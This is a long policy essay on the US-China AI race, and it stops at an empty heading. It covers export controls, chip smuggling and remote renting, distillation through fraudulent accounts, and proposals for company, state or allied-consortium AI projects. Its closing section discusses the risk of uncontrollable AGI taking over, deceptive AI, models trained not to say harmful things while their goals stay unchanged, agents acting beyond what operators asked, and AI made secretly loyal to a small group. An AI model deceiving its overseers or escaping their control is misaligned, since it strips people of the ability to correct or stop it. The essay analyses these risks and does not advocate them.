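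All of these measurements have two limitations. They cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers may have better ones in private. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and it says Chinese companies are also beginning to keep their best models to themselves. The measurements also show how long ago American companies had what China has now, whereas the strategy depends on how long China will take to reach what American companies have today. The two periods are equal only if both sides keep advancing at the same steady rate. If China has just lost some of its chips, it will take longer to catch up than the measured gap.

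With a gap of six to eight months, 2026 looks more like Anthropic's second scenario than its first. To reach the target, the coalition would have to make its lead 1.5 to 4 times as long.

### Converting chips into months

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how large an advantage in chips this would take:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If computing power grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power, their algorithms are equally efficient, and each side's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = R, so t = log R / log g.

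The growth rates are illustrative assumptions, so this calculation is not a forecast. With an 11-fold compute advantage, the lead is ln 11 / ln 15 = 2.40 / 2.71 = 0.89 years, or about 11 months. A 12-month lead needs a 15-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead needs 15 × 15, or 225-fold. The advantage that Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls would therefore produce a lead just short of the 12 months at the bottom of its target range and far short of the 24 months at the top.

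| Compute ratio | Lead if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Lead if it grows 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 11 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 50 | 17 months | 14 months |
| 225 | 24 months | 19 months |

At 15-fold annual growth, each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power adds only about three months to the lead. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. If a perfect blockade left China with only the chips it made itself, the ratio would be about 50 and the lead about 17 months, still short of two years.

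The ratio is uncertain. 80,000 Hours says the United States already has roughly 16 times China's computing power, more than the 11-fold advantage that Anthropic's source expects after a tightening.

The formula roughly matches other estimates. With a ratio of 16, it gives a lead of 12 months, and researchers cited by 80,000 Hours put China about 13 months behind on computing power alone. The measured gap is about half that. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to copying, which it says helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Dividing the ratio by four reduces the formula's result to six months, close to the measured gap. This agreement is only weak evidence for the formula, since the estimates may rest on similar assumptions.

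The formula treats each country as one developer, but companies divide the chips between them and use many to serve customers instead of training new models. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips in one project, it could be closer to the leader than the national ratio suggests. The formula also assumes that China's compute grows as fast as America's, which export controls are supposed to prevent. If China's compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, it would need 13 months to make up an 11-fold gap, and the gap would widen in the meantime.

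AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest factor to include. It shortens the lead in months if it helps both sides equally, as the right-hand column of the table shows, and lengthens it if it helps only the leader. Anthropic expects it to lengthen the lead, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build better AI researchers. If the leader's algorithms improved sixfold in a year while the follower's still improved threefold, an 11-fold advantage would become 22-fold, and the follower would need 14 months to close it, up from 11. But some of the new ideas would leak out, which would reduce the gain.

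A lead in months also doesn't measure how much the leader can do with it. Six months of very rapid progress might separate a model that finds a few software flaws from one that can break into almost anything, and so might matter much more than two years of slow progress.

### Smuggled and rented chips

80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. This is surprising after several rounds of American export controls. The first round took effect in October 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

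Chinese companies buy some chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers bring in other chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. 80,000 Hours describes another case in which smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand.

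Pressure on the countries that chips pass through on their way to China can help. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

Most of the leakage, however, comes from renting, which lets a Chinese company use chips that are outside China. Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train their model there and fly home with it.

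The wording of the controls made this possible. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered a data centre that kept the chips and rented out access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then multiplied in the countries around China to meet Chinese demand.

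BIS closed most of the gap in November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, though law firms date the release to the 16th. The rule took effect on 19 November. (The government has used "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general since September.)

The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips'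 combined speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites. If each of the servers in Malaysia held the usual eight chips, the four engineers had rented more than three times that many.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company needs permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a large job across them. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The bureau regards these countries as likely routes for diversion.

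The rule leaves some room for Chinese companies. A sender needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the final customer. A chain of intermediaries can hide that customer, although the sender now has to investigate who owns its customers. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so it could permit rentals. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of retailers and social media companies, but the same chips can often train other kinds of AI, so inspectors may find it hard to tell what a tenant is doing with them.

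However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the bureau removed an export control on model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. Removing it may change little in practice, but someone who stole the weights of a frontier model would not need to rent the chips to train one.

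Early reports suggest the curbs on renting are having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed new models because it could get fewer advanced chips, and Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in the region. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to nine months if supply stays tight and copying becomes harder. Its article appeared about a week after the rule took effect, so it is too early to know how long the shortage will last.

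Some in Congress want to put such controls into law. Days before the rule came out, the chairmen of three House committees asked for four bills on chip controls, including the Remote Access Security Act, to be added to the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. A later administration could reverse a Commerce Department rule more easily than an act of Congress.

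### Copying the models

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to imitate them. It can do this without stealing anything from the leader's computers. The method is common in AI development, and a company can legitimately use it on its own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model without permission, often through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

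Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models.

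The accusers are mostly the US government and American companies that compete with the developers they accuse. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they depend on distillation. But Anthropic also cites Chinese sources. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own supply of training data.

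American companies can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's reasoning, so that copiers see only its final answers. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling without visible reasoning. Copying would also be harder for developers with fewer chips, since they need compute to train on what they copy.

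No defence is likely to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, because every paying customer gets answers that it could train on. A company could keep its best model private, but it would give up the revenue that pays for more chips. Distillation can only teach a model what another model already does, so it can shorten a lead, but a follower would need something more to overtake the leader.

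### Selling chips to China

While trying to stop smuggling, the US government relaxed its controls on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from January, ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse to license certain chips for China, and the bureau now reviews those applications case by case. 80,000 Hours reports that the government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, that month. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's chip industry.

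The main strategic argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, wanted to sell more chips there for this reason, and said Nvidia had lost its Chinese market because of export controls. Developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, but they have a reason to switch if they can't get them. DeepSeek is now rewriting its software for Huawei's chips.

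Amodei answers with his warning about filling China's data centres with American chips. He thinks the computing power matters more than the dependence. By the formula above, sales that doubled China's computing power would shorten the United States' lead by about three months. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese data-centre company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed concerns that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own.

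Beijing's response to the H200 supports Amodei on this point. The Chinese government does not intend to become dependent on foreign chips, since it tells its companies not to buy them even when chips are in short supply. Sales would give China computing power now and might do little to keep it as a customer.

Dependence also gives the seller little leverage when the buyer owns the chips, because they keep working after the seller stops supplying more. Renting out chips gives the United States more control, since the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access at any time. The dependence argument might therefore favour renting over selling, yet in 2026 the government made selling easier and renting harder.

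Nvidia, like Anthropic, has money at stake, because it profits from sales to China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, even though he had said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that every month counted.

### Whether the controls build a Chinese chip industry

Critics fear that the controls will help China in the long run by forcing it to make its own chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that Chinese companies are building alternatives and getting more out of the hardware they have, which makes American technological supremacy look less secure. If enough Chinese customers move to Huawei, it will have the money and experience to improve.

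Anthropic replies that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a large state fund for chipmakers years before the export controls, and would presumably have continued without them. The controls also restrict the tools China would need to make its own chips. The US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the American controls of December 2024 aimed to stop China from building an independent chip industry. That month the United States also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

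This is good evidence that China can't replace Nvidia soon, but it doesn't show whether the controls are speeding up the attempt. Chinese officials wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls, but Chinese AI companies had less reason to want one while they could buy better chips from Nvidia. Huawei's production may also still be rising, even as it falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

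Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls could leave China short of computing power for several years and also give it the customers and the motive to build an industry that eventually makes the controls useless. Amodei thinks the controls could slow China by a few years at most. A delay of that length covers the period he cares about if powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, but if it takes until the 2040s, the coalition will have used up its strongest means of pressure long before then.

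## Choosing who builds the AI: companies, the state or an allied consortium

The American lead of six to eight months belongs to a handful of private companies. The US government does not own their models, and its allies have even less say over them. The entente strategy needs whoever has the best AI to use it for the coalition's purposes, but Amodei's essay calls only for close cooperation between companies and democratic governments. Other writers have described three forms this could take. Companies could keep competing while the state helps them with chip policy, contracts and security. The state could merge their work into a project of its own. Allied countries could also own and govern a project together.

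| | Competing companies | Government project | Allied consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives and boards, within the law | The president, through a chain of command | Member governments, by weighted vote |
| Who pays | Investors and customers | Mostly taxpayers | Member governments and other shareholders |
| Who holds the model weights | Each company | The project, at guarded sites | Each founding member holds an encrypted part |
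| Who can say no | A company can refuse a customer; regulators and courts can stop a company | Congress and the courts | The United States on most questions, a group of founders on major ones |

The last column follows a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill. Other consortiums would have different rules.

### Leaving it to the companies

The first version, in which companies build the AI, needs no new institution, and most technologies with military uses have developed this way. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank and missile factory runs on electricity, but no government ever ran a crash programme to take over electricity. Armies also depend on steel, explosives and computers, which they buy. The essay argues that nationalising an industry on a large scale is costly, and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological superiority without doing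 so.

The comparison with steel is weakest on two risks that Aschenbrenner sees in powerful AI and that steel doesn't pose: a company's chief executive could use the product to overthrow the government, and a thief could steal the technology on a hard drive. He finds it absurd that the US government would let a start-up develop what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon in the world.

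### A government project

Aschenbrenner describes his alternative in "The Project", section IV of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted in 2024 that some kind of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government, so AI researchers would not necessarily become government employees. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

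He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option. In his view, companies can't defend themselves against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and competition would push them to rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single authority could use part of its lead to slow down. He also trusts the constitution, the courts and the military's habit of obeying the law more than the special governance structures of AI companies, one of which "collapsed the first time" it was tested. He notes that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies their own.

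Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards, though AI might replace those generals. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

A US president might be able to centralise frontier AI development without nationalising any companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use these powers to take so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model.

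The idea got official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the programme national priority, but it did not call for a merger of the companies involved. The programme would have paid the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long contracts, which made it closer to a very large subsidy than to the original Manhattan Project. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found broad support in both parties for beating China, but little interest in regulating the companies that would do it.

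### A consortium of allies

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, base their model on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose to share a global communications network that it could have built alone. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the network, with COMSAT as its manager. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the world. The Soviet rival, which started in 1971, stayed small.

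Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used international telephone lines. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% more, which those three countries could supply together. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

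Allies that invested got satellite service, a return on their money, free access to the inventions and technical data, and a chance at contracts when their firms were competitive on price and quality. They were also promised a renegotiation, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management away from COMSAT. The United States got a fast start and control of the early choices in exchange for less influence later.

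MacAskill adapts this to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included for their place in the chip supply chain. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract the work to one or more AI companies. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

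A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States might reach two-thirds of the votes without any help, because companies could own equity but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to it lapsed, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States would then need only the founders' consent. With nine founders, it would need five others to agree, so any four could block the decision.

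Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the centres. If the engineering allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. MacAskill proposes all this mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists.

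MacAskill suggests that Washington might accept such limits in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or sell to China. He concedes that these threats look far-fetched today but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is close.

The better-known model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Member states fund CERN according to their national income, and each has one vote in its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A CERN for AI could pool scientists and computing power, and might suit AI safety research, but the entente strategy could hardly use a laboratory that did no military work and published its findings. The United States would also be unlikely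 to accept one vote among many. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat because they expect AGI, like satellites, to be mainly a commercial product.

Satellites mattered much less to armies than AGI would, though, and even so the armed forces built separate classified systems. American rules on military technology kept some technical information from Intelsat. The allies of the 1960s had little to bargain with, because the United States didn't need their technology. Today it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which puts allies in a stronger position to demand a share and could make the negotiations much longer.

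### Which would be fastest

Merging the American projects would give one team four or five times as much computing power as the largest of them has alone, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). Berg and Ho, who wrote it for the research group Epoch AI, count this as roughly a year of progress in scaling. With heavy investment as well, they thought a project could complete a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

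A year of growth in computing power adds less than a year of lead, because algorithms are improving too. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a fivefold increase in computing power is worth ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months, and a fourfold increase is worth about six. Adding this to the measured gap would put the United States 12 to 15 months ahead, just inside the range that Anthropic wants.

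China could cancel the gain if its government also pooled its leading companies' chips and multiplied its largest project's computing power by four or five. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls this quite likely, and adds that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. Large training runs also need smaller experiments first, which take time however many chips are available.

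A consortium could draw on still more money and talent, but allies would first have to negotiate its creation. The Intelsat negotiations took two years under unusually good conditions. Two years is too long if Anthropic is right that powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

### Which would be hardest to rob

A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and concludes that the present arrangement cannot continue. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to be strictly vetted, constantly monitored and made to work in rooms built for classified material, and he wants the state to protect the data centres.

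Forethought agrees that one project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to the government's protection. But it would also be a far more valuable target, so China might attack earlier and with more resources. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings that a spy could get in through. The government could instead require strict security at several companies, or provide it itself. Forethought suspects that merging the projects would do more to keep models from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying.

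A consortium would involve more countries and give more people access to the technology. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading beyond such a project, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable. Splitting and encrypting the weights helps less than it seems to, because the chips need the model in usable form while they run it. The encryption mostly protects stored copies, and works best against a member that wants to take sole control.

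### Safety and the concentration of power

Companies in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety. Merging them into one project would remove most of that pressure inside the West, though teams within the project might still compete. But competition also gives companies reasons to be careful. Rivals can expose faults in their models, publishing safety research can make them look more responsible, and a safer product can win customers, provided customers can tell that it is safer. Regulation could strengthen these incentives without a merger. Pausing to fix a problem might be politically impossible for a project founded to beat China, even if its lead were longer than any company's had been.

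Forethought concludes that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to notice that something was wrong. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be left with weaker ones. It would also be closely tied to the government, and a small group could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves because few outside experts could examine it. Designers could write rules for market access and independent oversight into the project, but a later leadership could drop those rules more easily than it could abolish competition by decree.

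The researchers hold this view loosely. They say that anyone who is very confident that a single project would be good shouldn't be, and they list ways in which they could be wrong themselves:

- Good enough security might be possible for one project but not for several.
- Governments might fail to regulate a race between companies.
- China might be unable to speed up in response, perhaps for lack of chips.
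- Someone might design a central project with checks that last.
- The danger from AI itself might outweigh the danger from whoever controls it.

The last of these may matter most. The researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for the ability to stop.

They also argue that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two builders can split the revenue and both make money. A leader whose AI improved itself could pull away from the others, but the government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. The state would get involved because of AI's military importance,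 but it could do so as a customer and partner.

MacAskill is also concerned about the concentration of power, but this leads him to tentatively favour an international project over the alternatives. He thinks each member would insist on safeguards because it feared the others, and that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one democracy. He still worries about bureaucracy and how untested the arrangement is. Although both plans are "centralised", his would take power away from Washington, while Aschenbrenner's would add to it.

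Allies would do best under MacAskill's plan, which would give them votes, equity, data centres and a switch. Under the company version they would be customers and suppliers. Aschenbrenner would offer close allies a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the secret agreement, passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Given that precedent, allies should be cautious about such a pact and would want a treaty ratified by the Senate.

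### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

The Manhattan Project shows that the American state can move extremely fast once it is convinced, but also that convincing it can take a long time. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Einstein's 1939 letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

An AI project would be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from almost all of Congress and even from the vice-president. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, and the training run Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, which would be difficult to hide. A project could still try to keep its weights and newest methods secret, but Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the bomb's design,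 and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

An AI project could match the Manhattan Project's spending more easily than the name suggests. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in a year, equal to about $122 billion when Berg and Ho were writing in 2025, and the Apollo programme took 0.8%, or $244 billion. They projected that American buyers would spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware over the following years if the existing trend continued. The state had to fund the bomb because nobody else would, but private investors are already funding AI on that scale, so a government project would mainly change who controls the chips.

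Many companies worked on the Manhattan Project, including DuPont and Union Carbide, which ran enormous plants. But the US government owned everything they made, and none of them had its own atomic bomb to sell. An AI project would start with several companies that already have working models, shareholders and foreign customers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to create an industry, while the head of an AI project would have to take over an existing one and might lose some of its best engineers.

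### What the United States is doing

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research. Private companies supply much of the technology. The mission makes the state a major user of AI, but it is not a government attempt to build AGI.

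A dispute in early 2026 tested whether an AI company could restrict the military's use of its model. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as essential and the second treated it as too dangerous to buy.

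On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic had avoided handing over an unrestricted model, but had not stopped the government from punishing it for refusing. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier and Anthropic could still sell to private customers, but neither would have an alternative under a single national project.

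Arguments about ownership resumed that summer. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that every major revolution in information technology brings calls for political control. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy over federal stakes in private companies. From the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued that oligarchs should not control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. His diagnosis is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he worries more about the owners than about China.

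The government chose a lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checks. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies had agreed by early December to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to hold the committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

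In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force coordinates policy and, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes, is not a research laboratory, although its name suggests Aschenbrenner's project. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. They have 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. When it began work, the Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from foreign misuse (Bracewell,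 *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

This is still the first version, in which companies build the AI, but the state is becoming more forceful. Companies make the decisions, raise most of the money and hold the weights. The government can reward them, threaten them and ask them to report, but it has not taken responsibility for building the AI or secured a reliable right to stop it. Allies have gained nothing comparable to a vote in Intelsat. No foreign government signed the Accord, and a country that wants a say over American models must rely on what it can withhold. Most countries have very little to withhold, though the Netherlands has a great deal.

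## Racing without losing control of the AI

Whoever builds the coalition's AI has to be able to control it. If AI systems pursue goals nobody chose and people can no longer stop them, it hardly matters which country built them. The entente strategy therefore assumes that safety research will keep up with the race, or that the lead will be long enough to let the coalition wait for that research. Max Tegmark, replying to Amodei in October 2024, argued that the race would end in disaster for whoever won it.

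### The suicide race

Tegmark's argument in *The Hopium Wars* has four steps:

1. If the United States and its allies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Each side will then cut corners on safety in order to finish first.
3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner will probably build something it can't control.
4. An uncontrolled AGI would be a catastrophe for both sides.

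Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either of them finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His argument assumes only that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it, whenever that is.

Tegmark spends most of the essay on the third step. He thinks AGI would be more like a new, smarter species than like the steam engine, so he expects it to take over unless someone finds a way to prevent that. He complains that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which may leave whatever goals they have unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and says research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He doesn't accept secrecy as an excuse, because even a company that lost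 the race would want the winner to keep control of its AGI, and so would have no good reason to hide a method that worked.

Tegmark had limited evidence in 2024. One reader went through his examples of deceptive AI and thought only two gave any reason to expect deception. Events in 2026 provided better examples.

The first step is also open to doubt. Scott Alexander argued in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. In his account, they accept being a year or two behind on models and hope to win by putting weaker AI to work sooner in factories, robots and drones. If he is right, China was not yet in the race that Tegmark describes, though an American sprint could still draw it in.

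### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and better military equipment. Each government would set binding safety standards for it, as governments already do for drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products.

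Under Tegmark's proposal, AGI would have to meet the strictest safety standards. Regulators already expect a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of melting down in a year. Tegmark wants similar numerical guarantees for AGI. The rules would cover development as well as release, because AGI could become dangerous before anyone sells it. Companies that wanted to profit from AGI would first have to work out how to control it. He thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be acceptable.

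Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt standards out of self-interest, because neither wants its own companies to build something that overthrows its government. This would not require countries to trust each other at the start. The two countries could then harmonise their rules and press others to follow.

This works only if both governments believe in the danger. If Beijing thought AGI was controllable, or Washington thought Beijing did, self-interest would favor racing to build it. Defining a tool as any AI that people can control is also a problem, because a regulator would have to find out whether a system is controllable before knowing which rules apply. Many of today's agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would look like tools until one did something its operators had not asked for.

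### Using a lead to buy time

Supporters agree with Tegmark that close competition makes developers careless, but they see this as a reason to get further ahead. In February 2025, Amodei told Schneider it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down on its own. But he said export controls could create a margin, and that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its AI safe. He added that this might prove futile.

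A developer two years ahead of its rival can stop for six months of safety work and still be 18 months ahead, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind. The reply therefore depends on the size of the lead. The measured gap is six to eight months, so a six-month stop would use up most or all of it.

Even a large lead makes only the leader's own AI safer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* warns that whatever worries people about the best American models will appear in Chinese models about six months later. If the follower skips the safety work, the leader has only postponed the disaster by the length of its lead. To prevent it, the leader would have to publish its safety methods and hope that the follower used them, or use its own AI as a defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that well-built AI will probably be among the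 best tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

As AI becomes more capable, a lead is worth more, but the AI may also be harder to control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

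### A model of the race

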